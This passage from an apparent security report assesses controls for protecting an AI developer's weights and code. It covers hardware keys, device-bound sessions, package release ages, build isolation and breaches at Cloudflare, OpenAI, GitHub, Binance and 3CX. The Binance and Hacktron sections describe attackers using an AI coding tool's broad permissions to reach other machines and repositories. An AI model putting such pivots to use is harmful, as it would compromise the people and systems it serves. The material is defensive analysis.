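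| Hardware keys | Given to all employees afterwards | Already required for every application |
| Result | Intruders in internal systems until 9 August | No login succeeded |
| Accounts affected | 209 customers, 93 users of its Authy login app | None found |

Twilio first counted about 125 affected customers, then raised that number twice as the investigation went on. The harm also spread to its customers' users. The messaging app Signal, which used Twilio to verify phone numbers, notified about 1,900 of its users.

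The attacks on Cloudflare and Twilio are about as close to a natural experiment as the public record gets. Cloudflare says the attacks had very similar characteristics, and evidence from the attackers' server showed that they were also targeting Twilio. The comparison is imperfect because Twilio doesn't say how many employees fell for the messages or which second factor they used, and because Cloudflare also responded quickly. Its employees reported the texts within a minute or so, and two minutes later the security team confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site.

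Without the hardware keys, Cloudflare's quick response would more likely have limited a break-in than prevented it. Cloudflare suspended affected accounts as it found them, but it didn't finish resetting the stolen passwords until 47 minutes after the first report, and an attacker who relays codes in real time needs only seconds.

The logs matter more than the comparison with Twilio because they show that someone with the correct password tried to log in and failed at the hardware key. This is first-grade evidence, in which a control stopped a recorded attack. The account comes from Cloudflare and also promotes several of its products, but other companies make the keys.

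Training is probably a poor substitute for credentials tied to hardware, because few companies could train their staff to be reliable enough. Three of the 76 recipients, about 4%, entered a password. For a 95% chance that none of the 76 would do so, each recipient's chance would have to be below about 0.07%, or one in 1,500, if they act independently.

Hardware keys can protect even older applications that don't support them, which answers a common objection to requiring the keys. Cloudflare put such applications behind a gateway that requires the key first, so the applications themselves needed no changes. The gateway doesn't help if an attacker can bypass it, for example because the application also accepts a password directly. Cloudflare left its employees no weaker alternative, saying in a later post that it had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021.

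### Google's clean record

Google began requiring physical keys in early 2017. In *Google* (2018), the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported the company's statement that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since then. The Washington Times (2018) quoted a spokesperson as saying there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers".

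The statement covers a large number of employees but only about a year and a half, and it gives no earlier rate for comparison. If Google had previously suffered one takeover a year, it would have had about a 22% chance of going 18 months without one by luck alone. If it had suffered ten a year, that chance would have been negligible. The statement would also omit any account takeover that nobody noticed.

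Google's experience supports the case for hardware keys but doesn't establish it on its own. Cloudflare's blocked logins are stronger evidence, even though they involved only three passwords. Together, the two cases make using hardware keys against phishing one of the better-supported controls available to an AI developer. Neither shows how well the keys would work against an intelligence service that knows about them and attacks by another route.

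### Lost keys and new keys

Employees lose hardware keys, so a company needs a way to let them back in. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who phones with a convincing story, an attacker can get a valid key by calling, and the cryptography won't protect the account.

Twilio concluded that the 2022 attackers were probably also behind an incident that June, in which a caller talked an employee into handing over credentials. The attackers also registered additional devices of their own on 93 Authy accounts. Authy isn't an employee login system, but in those systems too, an attacker who can register a new device doesn't need to steal the existing one.

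The simplest precaution is to give each employee two keys, so that someone who loses one can use the other to approve its replacement without going through recovery. For a first key, W3C describes an employer who mails a key with the credential already on it and sends the temporary PIN separately, so that a thief who intercepts the parcel can't use the key. An employee who loses everything could be required to appear in person, or on video with a manager who knows them. These measures are sensible, but neither Twilio nor Cloudflare describes an attack that any of these measures stopped, so they remain fourth-grade.

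### What the key leaves exposed

After collecting the password and code, the fake page sent to Cloudflare's employees would have started a download of remote-control software. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its endpoint security would have blocked the installation. If the software had run, the attackers could have controlled the employee's machine and would no longer have needed to log in from their own.

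A hardware key protects the login itself. After login, the server usually gives the browser a session cookie, which authenticates later requests. Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that a thief with a copied cookie doesn't have to defeat the password, the second factor or the passkey. An attacker gained access to CircleCI's production systems this way.

The key also doesn't help much once an intruder controls the employee's machine. The intruder can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session. Some companies require another touch of the key before a sensitive action. Anthropic, for example, requires a physical key when an employee requests access to model weights. The extra step gives the employee a chance to notice something odd, but an employee who touches a key thirty times a day may do it again without much thought.

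### Sessions tied to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is meant to make copied cookies useless. Engineers at Google edit the specification, and W3C published the first public draft as *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025). DBSC uses hardware because malware on a machine can read the same files and memory as the browser. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, conclude that no operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft with software alone.

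A guide for developers by Google's Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, describes the process:

1. After the login, the server invites the browser to bind the session to the device.
2. The browser has the machine's security chip create a key pair, and it sends the public key to the server.
3. The server links that public key to the session and replaces the long-lived cookie with a short-lived one. In Rubery's example, a 30-day cookie gives way to one that lasts 10 minutes.
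4. When the short-lived cookie expires, the browser holds back the user's next request and asks for a new cookie. The server answers with a challenge.
5. The chip signs the challenge. If the signature is valid, the server issues another 10-minute cookie and the browser sends the request it was holding.

The last two steps repeat throughout the session without the user seeing them. WebAuthn differs mainly in that a person must approve each login, which would be impractical if it meant touching a key every 10 minutes.

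A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires. After that, the server requires a signature made with a key stored in a chip in the employee's computer.

The draft acknowledges limits to DBSC's protection. While malware is on the device, it can probably still get the chip to sign challenges, even though it can't take the key away. Malware already there when the session begins can do more harm, because it can bind the session to a key the attacker controls. DBSC also doesn't show the server whether the device is healthy.

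Tying credentials to hardware forces the intruder to keep working through the employee's machine. That is slower and riskier than working from elsewhere, and it gives endpoint detection software more chances to notice the intrusion. The benefit therefore depends on how good that software is. At CircleCI, the antivirus software missed the malware.

With single sign-on, each application behind the login service has its own cookie. If only the login service binds its session, a thief can still copy the applications' cookies. Malware that runs briefly on the machine can also open a new session at one of those applications and bind it to a key the attacker controls, because many login services don't ask for a password again. The W3C draft proposes that applications accept only the key already registered with the login service. Ackerman and colleagues listed this as work in progress in April 2026,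 along with a way to bind sessions to a key that existed before the login, such as a hardware security key. For a company with dozens of internal tools, these two features may matter more than anything Google has released so far.

### Twelve hours against ten minutes

Shortening a token's lifetime limits how long an intruder can use a stolen copy. If an intruder copies a 12-hour token at a random moment in its life, they have 6 hours left on average and 12 at most. With a 10-minute token, they have 5 minutes on average and 10 at most, so the window is 72 times shorter.

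The longer the intruder waits to use the token, the less likely it is to work. If the token's lifetime is L and the intruder waits for a time d, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L.

| Delay before use | 12-hour token still works | 10-minute token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 0% |

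These figures hold only if the thief can't renew the token. Many ordinary sessions renew with each use, so a thief may be able to keep a 12-hour session going for much longer. Renewing a device-bound session requires the chip.

Short token lifetimes work best against thieves who are slow to use what they steal. Ackerman and colleagues describe a market where criminals bundle and resell stolen access, and a token that expires in 10 minutes has no resale value. In the Okta breach, if the sessions had been device-bound with 10-minute cookies, nearly all of the tokens in the support files would have expired before the intruder opened them. The intruder could not have renewed them without being on the customers' machines.

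Ten minutes is enough time for a fast, targeted attacker. The people who attacked Twilio and Cloudflare built a page to relay one-time codes, which typically last about 30 seconds, so ten minutes would have been plenty for them. It is also long enough to create another credential that lasts for months, if the employee has the right to do so. Shortening sessions therefore does little if those sessions can still issue long-lived access tokens.

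Credential lifetimes can only be shortened so far, because each renewal uses the security chip, which other programs share and which limits how often it signs. Rubery warns that too many renewals can exceed that limit, and the browser may then skip renewal.

### Has session theft fallen?

Device-bound sessions went from trials to general use during 2026. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, dates the Windows release to Chrome 145, while Ackerman and colleagues date it to Chrome 146. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced general availability for organisations' and individuals' Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. The protection is on by default, and administrators can't turn it off.

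Other platforms are behind. Support for Macs began with Chrome 147, but in August Helme found that Google was still releasing it in stages and withholding it from some users as a control group (*Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*). In February, *Intent to Ship*, an entry in Chrome's feature tracker (Chromestatus, 2026), listed no position from the developers of Firefox's or Safari's browser engines. Websites also have to add support, and the tools for doing so are new. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) describes the support in Microsoft's .NET 11 as experimental.

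Report URI, a web security company, was one of the first services outside Google to use DBSC for everyone. Helme's *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026) reports that the company has offered device-bound sessions at every login since 1 September, and that 67.7% of active sessions were bound three weeks later. This figure measures coverage, not theft, and is likely higher than most services would see because most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals.

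Google is the only company here to report an effect on theft. Ackerman and colleagues write that they have seen "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but they don't say how large the reduction was, what period it covers or how they measured it.

Even a large drop in theft among protected sessions could overstate the benefit, because thieves may have moved to unprotected ones. If an intruder infects three employees' machines at a company with Report URI's level of coverage, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of the three sessions is unbound and can still be copied. Google's control groups might eventually give a fairer comparison, if Google measures theft in them and publishes the results.

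Google's statement is better than a promise because it describes an outcome on a service with an enormous number of users. But it doesn't describe any attack that device binding stopped or limited, and nobody outside Google can check it. For now, device-bound sessions have only the fourth grade of evidence, though Google's statement is an encouraging hint of something better. The design is sound enough that I would be surprised if it had no effect.

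An AI developer can get more from DBSC than a public website can, because it can choose its employees' machines and browsers and refuse unbound sessions for sensitive systems. A public website has to accept whatever browser its visitors use, so DBSC is built to fall back to ordinary cookies when a device doesn't support it. The developer still has to check that the binding works. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes two faults that silently turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones.

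### Programs that log in

Much of the access inside a software company is by programs that run without a person present, such as build systems that fetch code, scripts that copy backups and monitoring tools that read logs. These programs can't touch a security key, and WebAuthn requires the server to confirm that a person was present. DBSC doesn't solve this either, because it protects browser sessions.

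The closest equivalent for programs is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) presents it as the counterpart of DBSC for OAuth, a common system for giving applications access to accounts. The program holds a private key and signs a proof with each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. If the key is stored in a file next to the token, an intruder can copy both. Storing the key in a security chip in the server prevents it from being copied, but an intruder who controls the server can still use the key there, as with a laptop.

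Many services still accept a plain password or a long-lived token from a program. If a company can't replace these credentials, it can limit what each one may do, accept it only from known servers and make it expire soon. After its breach, Twilio began refreshing the tokens for its Okta-connected applications more often.

Cloudflare's hardware keys stopped an attack in July 2022. Sixteen months later, an intruder got in using four credentials that had been stolen in the Okta breach, still worked, and didn't require anyone to touch a key.

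## Malicious software packages on developers' machines

Hardware keys protect logins, but malware can arrive inside software that an employee installs for work on a machine where they have already logged in. In May 2026, one such campaign reached two employees' machines at OpenAI and a developer's machine at Mistral.

### How a library gets its user's rights

Developers build most programs with packages, which are libraries of code that other people publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package usually depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. A tool called a package manager downloads them all, so one command can bring in hundreds of packages by authors the developer has never heard of.

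Any of those packages may run code on the machine. Some package managers run a package's setup script during installation, if it has one. Python runs a library's code when a program loads the library, and a code editor runs its extensions at startup. Attackers used all three methods in May 2026.

The operating system treats code from a malicious package as a program that the employee chose to run. The code can open the employee's files, read saved logins and send them over the internet without asking for a password. The attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the machine, because package managers are designed to work this way.

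Machines used for AI research are probably more exposed than most, because researchers constantly try new tools, often want the latest version, and run code that strangers published alongside a paper. The risk from any one package is tiny, but the total risk grows with the number installed. If each package had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious (an invented figure), someone who installed 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of installing a malicious one. Among 100 such researchers, all installing different packages, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

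### Two devices at OpenAI

On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). Developers download some of these packages tens of millions of times a week (Tom's Hardware, *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub*). The malware stole credentials and spread into other publishers' packages. The attackers call their campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, and the security company Socket dates its start to 29 April and suspects a group named TeamPCP (heise online, *Supply chain attack on TanStack*).

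OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the malicious versions, reports that the malware reached two employee devices. OpenAI saw unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that those employees could open. It confirmed that the attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories but no other information or code.

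OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

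The affected repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Operating systems use these certificates to check who made an app, so a thief could use them to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as the real one. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates but replaced them all as a precaution.

Replacing the certificate took a month on Macs. Cancelling the old one at once could have stopped people from opening newly downloaded copies of the genuine apps, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. In the meantime, it worked to prevent any more software signed with the old certificate from passing notarisation, Apple's check of an app before release. A Mac would then block a fake app by default, although its owner could override this.

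Two days is early for findings like these. The same campaign reached Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, through its build servers on 11 May. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) explains that the company thought it had replaced every exposed credential but had missed one. On 14 May an intruder began using that credential to copy the company's repositories, and eventually copied all of them. On 13 May, Grafana Labs could have sincerely published a statement as reassuring as OpenAI's.

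After an incident in March involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had sped up its rollout of new package settings, including a minimum age for new releases. The rollout was phased, and according to OpenAI's statement, the two machines "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download".

Both infected machines lacked the settings, which is some evidence that the settings help. How strong the evidence is depends on how many machines already had them, which OpenAI doesn't say. If a share *c* of machines had the settings, and the settings made no difference, the chance that two randomly infected machines would both lack them is (1 − *c*)². That is 25% if half the machines had the settings, which could easily be coincidence, and 1% if 90% had them.

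OpenAI's logs may contain better evidence, such as a record of the package manager blocking one of the malicious versions on a machine with the new settings. That would show the control stopping an attack. OpenAI doesn't mention any such case.

### What Mistral has confirmed

Mistral publishes software packages that let customers use its models from their own programs. In a security advisory, Mistral (2026) confirmed that a worm, a program that spreads itself, had led to compromised versions of these packages being published on the npm and PyPI registries. Its investigation, which closed on 14 May, found that "an affected developer device was involved" and that the attack did not affect its infrastructure. The advisory doesn't explain how the worm got from the device to the registries.

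The nine malicious versions on npm could not run because they called for a file that didn't exist. But with the PyPI version, when a program on a Linux machine loaded the library, the malware started a background process that collected credentials. People who load Mistral's library are mostly building something with AI models, so this package was particularly likely to end up on AI engineers' machines.

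TeamPCP claims to have taken much more. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* reports that the group demanded $25,000 for what it said were Mistral's repositories and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. The article describes the claims as "strictly unverified". Mistral has confirmed an infected device and compromised packages, but its advisory doesn't mention stolen repositories. The group's claim is very weak evidence, because people selling stolen data have a reason to exaggerate.

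### From one install to GitHub's own code

The TanStack attack also reached GitHub through Nx, a company that makes tools for building software. Hsu's *Postmortem* reconstructs the first part of this chain almost to the second.

On 11 May, a contributor to Nx installed the packages for a project that belonged to another organisation. One of them was a malicious version of a TanStack package, published 77 minutes earlier. Its setup script ran malware that stole the contributor's GitHub token and began using it within 74 seconds. The attacker had access to Nx's repositories for a week without anyone noticing, although GitHub's audit log recorded suspicious activity.

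On 18 May the attacker used the contributor's identity to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. Microsoft's extension store sent its usual new-release email. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release happened to read it and withdrew the extension 11 minutes later.

By then a GitHub employee's machine had probably already run it. *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* (Wales, 2026) reports that GitHub detected the compromise that day, removed the extension and isolated the machine. The attacker claimed to have about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Wales, GitHub's chief information security officer, called this number "directionally consistent" with the investigation so far. Wales doesn't name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories*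 (2026) and The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) identify it as Nx Console.

The GitHub employee could have been compromised without installing a TanStack package. An AI developer could control every package its employees install and still be exposed through the people who write the tools they use.

### A minimum age for new releases

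A minimum release age makes the package manager refuse any version younger than a set limit, in the hope that somebody else will find a malicious version before it reaches that age. In May 2026, detection was quick. The times below come from Hsu, Mistral, Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* and a copy of Mistral's npm advisory held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

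| Malicious release | How long people could download it |
|---|---|
| TanStack packages on npm | Until later the same evening; a researcher spotted them within 20 to 26 minutes |
| Mistral packages on npm | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Mistral package on PyPI | About 3 hours |
| Nx Console in Microsoft's store | About 17 minutes |
| Nx Console in Open VSX, a second store | About 36 minutes |

A one-day wait would have been long enough in every case. The version that the Nx contributor installed was 77 minutes old, so a one-hour wait would have let it through, although Hsu writes that a wait of any length would have blocked it. The researcher had spotted the attack about 50 minutes before that install, but public warnings don't protect people who haven't read them.

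Even if everyone waited to install new releases, someone would probably still find the malware, because at least some of the people looking for it don't need anyone to be infected first. An outside researcher found the malicious TanStack versions, and security companies can examine new releases whether or not anyone else installs them.

A bigger weakness is that the limit only works against malware that somebody discovers in time. The May releases tried to steal credentials from anyone who ran them, so many people had a chance to notice. An intelligence service that wanted one company's model weights would have good reason to make its malware harder to notice, and we can learn little from these cases about how long such a package would go undetected.

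A seven-day wait also delays fixes by a week, even for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, unless someone makes an exception. An exception removes this protection for that package, so someone has to check the new version by hand. I think the wait is usually worth it. A week is short compared with the LastPass case, where the engineer hadn't installed a fix for media software that had been available for more than two years.

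The setting can also fail without warning. The project the Nx contributor was working on had a seven-day limit, but it used an old version of the pnpm package manager, which didn't support the setting and ignored it. Hsu recommends an automatic check that stops the build if the package manager is too old. A limit on packages also doesn't cover editor extensions. The malicious Nx Console was available for 39 minutes across the two stores, so even an hour's wait before updating extensions would have kept it off the GitHub employee's machine.

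OpenAI and Nx had both already chosen the right control, a minimum release age, but it wasn't working on the affected machine. There is no recorded attack that a minimum release age stopped. The case for it is still stronger than for most controls without such a record, because the rule is simple enough that we can tell from a package's age and the limit whether a working package manager would have installed it.

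### Allowlisting and endpoint detection

Allowlisting lets a machine run only software that the company has approved. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors employee devices for signs of attack and helps staff contain attacks. Anthropic uses both, and says in its 2025 report on ASL-3 that they block "less sophisticated malware". The public record supports this modest claim, but not a much stronger one.

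Allowlisting works well against unfamiliar programs, such as the remote-control software that the 2022 phishing page would have sent to Cloudflare's employees, but poorly against malicious packages. These often consist of instructions for Python or another language tool that the company has approved because every developer needs it, so no unapproved program starts. A company could block all scripts, but then its researchers couldn't work.

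Developers also create new programs whenever they compile their code, and no list of approved programs can include them in advance. Companies therefore make exceptions, and the engineers who need the widest exceptions are probably often the ones with the widest access. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who called developers' laptops "among the hardest devices in an organization to lock down safely".

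EDR can catch an approved program doing something odd, such as collecting credentials from many places at once, but defenders have very little time to act. The malware on the Nx contributor's machine began using the stolen token within 74 seconds. In 2023, Cloudflare's security staff took up to 12 minutes to start investigating an alert, which was fast by the standards of these breaches. To prevent the theft at Nx, EDR would have had to block the malware automatically.

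Companies have had mixed success detecting malware on employee machines. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, noticed an infection on an engineer's computer in June 2026, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. In September, different malware got past the endpoint security tools on a second engineer's computer. CircleCI's antivirus software had also missed an intrusion. GitHub isolated an employee's machine on the day it was infected, which may have prevented further damage, but the attacker had apparently already copied thousands of repositories.

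Binance's response in June comes closest to second-grade evidence, meaning evidence that a control limited a recorded attack. But it supports monitoring employees' machines in general more than EDR in particular, because the published accounts don't identify the tool that raised the alarm.

"Less sophisticated" is also hard to define. The campaign that got into OpenAI's repositories also put nine versions of Mistral's packages on npm, none of which could run. Its malware did not have to be especially sophisticated, because developers' own tools downloaded and ran it.

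### Checking where a package comes from

A company can accept packages only from a registry it trusts, or from its own copy of one. It can also require provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced the package. These checks block look-alike downloads and versions that a thief builds on another computer and uploads with a stolen password.

Provenance checks did not help against the malicious TanStack packages, which carried valid provenance because the attackers had abused TanStack's own release process. Microsoft's extension store accepted the malicious version of Nx Console after running signature checks and a basic malware scan.

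OpenAI was introducing both a minimum release age for packages and software to validate their provenance. Only the minimum age would clearly have kept these packages out. Provenance checks are still worth having against cruder attacks, but the accounts from May 2026 describe a very large attack that got past them and don't mention any that they stopped.

### AI coding tools

An AI coding tool needs broad permissions to be useful. It reads files, runs commands and installs packages, and employees often connect it to code repositories and chat services. Whoever controls the tool can use those permissions. The Hacktron researchers used Codex's permissions to get from an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account to the company's main code repository.

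Attackers used a company's own AI tool in a far more damaging way on the path to the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. By Binance's account, the attack began on employees' machines. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, as Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports:

- **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, searched online for a popular AI coding tool. The engineer ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. This was the infection that Binance noticed, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
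- **September:** Fake recruiters interviewed a second engineer and asked for a coding test, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer. Malware ran while the engineer was setting it up.
- **20 October:** From that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One of them was the engineer from June.
- **29 October:** The attackers logged on to one wallet engineer's machine and used credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

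An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

Much of this resembles the earlier breaches. The engineer from June had a new computer and new credentials, but by October that computer held a token for deploying software, much as CircleCI's engineer could always create production tokens. The AI tool made the difference in the third step by connecting an ordinary engineer's computer to two far more important ones. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack.

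The published accounts don't explain how the attackers used the tool to take control of the other machines. The tool may have had permissions there that it didn't need, in which case narrower permissions would have stopped this step. Or it may have had a flaw that the attackers might have been able to exploit even with narrower permissions. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but no recorded attack has tested the new version.

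An AI developer has more reason to worry about this than most companies, because its employees use such tools heavily and connect them to its most sensitive code. The developer can give each tool only the permissions that the current task requires, and it can prevent a tool on one employee's machine from running commands on another's. Both precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is only fourth-grade.

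A minimum age for packages would probably not have helped at Binance. The tampered Homebrew came through a search advertisement and the fake recruiters sent the coding test, so neither had to pass a package manager's age check.

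## Isolated build and signing environments

The Binance theft ended with a malicious script on a machine that could move the money. The equivalent at an AI developer would be malicious code on a machine that has loaded the weights. An intruder could put it there through the build system, which produces the programs that run in the training cluster and on the servers that answer customers' requests.

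A company can require a security key and a colleague's approval when an employee requests the weights, but a server loads them automatically every time it starts. Anyone who can alter the server's software can therefore get the weights without a colleague's approval. One altered program can also end up on thousands of machines. The intruder would still have to get the copied weights out of the network.

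### How a hardened build works

A hardened build lets employees write code on their own machines but not produce the version that runs in production. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes one such system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for trustworthy builds, borrows some of its main ideas. Between them, Google's account and the current and earlier versions of SLSA give roughly these steps:

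1. The build system takes source code only from the company's repository, after at least one engineer other than the author has approved it.
2. It starts a fresh machine for each build and destroys the machine afterwards, so malware from one build can't wait there for the next.
3. Employees can request a build, but they can't log in to the machine or change anything while it runs.
4. The build uses a fixed list of outside packages and identifies each one by its hash, and it stops if a hash doesn't match.
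5. A separate service holds the signing keys, where code running inside the build can't read them.
6. That service signs the provenance, a record of the source code, packages and settings that went into the build and the hash of the program that came out.
7. Before a program may run, the production system checks its provenance against a policy and refuses the program if anything is missing or wrong.

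Without the seventh step, an intruder with an engineer's permissions could bypass the build system and run a program compiled on the engineer's laptop, so the first six steps would achieve little.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels. The numbers are unrelated to RAND's SL3 or Anthropic's ASL-3.

| Level | What it requires | How hard it is to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|
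| Build L0 | Nothing | There is none to forge |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Trivial |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Takes a flaw that most adversaries could not exploit |

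The large step in SLSA is from L2 to L3. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk for the security organisation OWASP, offers a practical test, which is whether an attacker who completely controls one build can still produce provenance that others will trust. This may be possible at L2 but should not be at L3.

L3 leaves out two of the seven steps. The top level of an older version of SLSA required two-person review of the source code and "hermetic" builds, which declare every package in advance and can't fetch anything else. The current build levels require neither, although SLSA has since restored rules about source code in a separate track. A build platform can therefore fully meet L3 and still download a malicious package if the build instructions include that step.

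### 3CX: from a home computer to the build servers

In 2022 an employee of 3CX, which makes calling and video-conferencing software, installed X_TRADER, a program for professional futures traders, on a personal computer. *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, 3CX's account of its hired investigators' findings, traces the breach of the company's network to that installation.

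The program contained malware, even though it came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, and carried that company's valid digital signature. Mandiant concluded that the intruder stole the employee's 3CX login from the computer. Two days after the infection, the intruder used the login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN. The intruder then collected more credentials, moved between machines and eventually took over the systems that built 3CX's Windows and Mac software.

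Those servers both compiled and signed the software, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. Customers began downloading altered versions in March 2023. Mandiant did not know how many of 3CX's more than 600,000 customer organisations installed one. The intruders picked a smaller group of organisations for further attacks. These were in the defence and cryptocurrency sectors, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*. Mandiant attributes the operation to North Korea with high confidence.

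Outside security firms discovered the altered 3CX software when they found malware on customers' machines, and 3CX announced the problem on 30 March. An AI developer might not get such a warning if an intruder altered a program that ran only on the developer's own servers, because no customer would have a copy to examine.

The 3CX breach shows more clearly than the others that an intruder can get from an employee's own computer to a build system. It offers less evidence about how to prevent this, because 3CX doesn't explain how the intruder used stolen logins to get into the build servers, or whether the VPN required a second factor. The stolen logins would have been less useful if no employee could log in to the build servers, but the investigators don't make that argument.

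Trading Technologies retired X_TRADER in April 2020, but somebody signed the malicious version with the company's certificate in November 2021. Trading Technologies counted 97 people who downloaded it. A retired product should have no new signatures, so if the signing took place on the company's own systems, which nobody has established, an alert on every use of the certificate would have been very easy to interpret.

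### OpenAI's signing job

The OpenAI incident of March 2026 began in an automated signing job, not on an employee's machine. The job signs OpenAI's Mac apps and runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs such jobs on demand. On 31 March, attackers compromised the Axios package, and the job downloaded and ran a malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT, Codex and other Mac apps as OpenAI's, and to the material used to notarise apps.

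OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen, although it concluded that the malware probably had not taken it. It based that conclusion on when the malware ran, how the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and unspecified "other mitigating factors". This probably means that the malware ran before the certificate arrived, but OpenAI doesn't give the sequence.

OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration with two parts. The job referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can later move to different code, instead of a hash that identifies one exact version. The job also set no minimum age for new packages. Both are failures of the fourth step, fixed dependencies.

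OpenAI corrected the configuration, hired an outside forensics firm and released new versions of its Mac apps under a new certificate. It also stopped further notarisation with the old certificate and gave users until 8 May to update before revoking it. It reviewed every notarisation made with the exposed material and found only expected ones. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had got a fake app past Apple by then, but it doesn't rule out that someone copied the certificate and never used it.

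Companies sometimes move sensitive work from laptops to hosted jobs because employees browse the web and open attachments on laptops. But a hosted job that installs the newest version of a package from a public registry shares one of a laptop's weaknesses, and this job could reach a signing certificate, a more valuable secret than most laptops hold. A separate signing service would have isolated the certificate. Malware in the job might still have gotten one bad file signed, but it could not have copied the certificate and used it to sign files elsewhere for months.

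OpenAI fixed how the job chose its packages. In May, malware on two employee devices exposed OpenAI's certificates. The company had already revoked its old Mac certificate, so the exposed Mac certificate was presumably the replacement. Mac users had to update a second time.

### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious packages

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 is the best-documented failure of a modern release system. Linsley (2026) published the project's own account, *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise*, on the day of the attack.

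That morning, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can with an open-source project. An automated job that measures package sizes ran the proposed code before anyone approved it. The code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's jobs shared. The outsider then withdrew the proposal.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated changes, each of which started the release job. The job loaded the altered cache, and the code hidden in the cache took the short-lived credential the job uses to publish packages. The code then used that credential to publish the 84 malicious versions directly.

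Most of the controls people recommend after a breach would not have prevented this one. Nobody stole a maintainer's password or long-lived token, and code review didn't fail, because the project never merged the malicious change. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, confirms that nobody modified the release job's instructions.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the provenance correctly named the repository, release job and build service. A company that checked whether the packages came from the expected builder would have accepted them.

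This kind of provenance proves which build service, job and repository produced a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that only the intended code ran during the build, or that the source code and its dependencies are harmless.

Even so, checking provenance is enough to catch many attacks. According to the blog AutoDoc Security Notes, the malicious versions of Axios in March 2026 had no provenance because the attackers uploaded them by hand with a stolen token, whereas real Axios releases come from a verified pipeline. A package manager that required provenance could have refused the malicious versions, though the same check would have failed against 2026's other large package attack.

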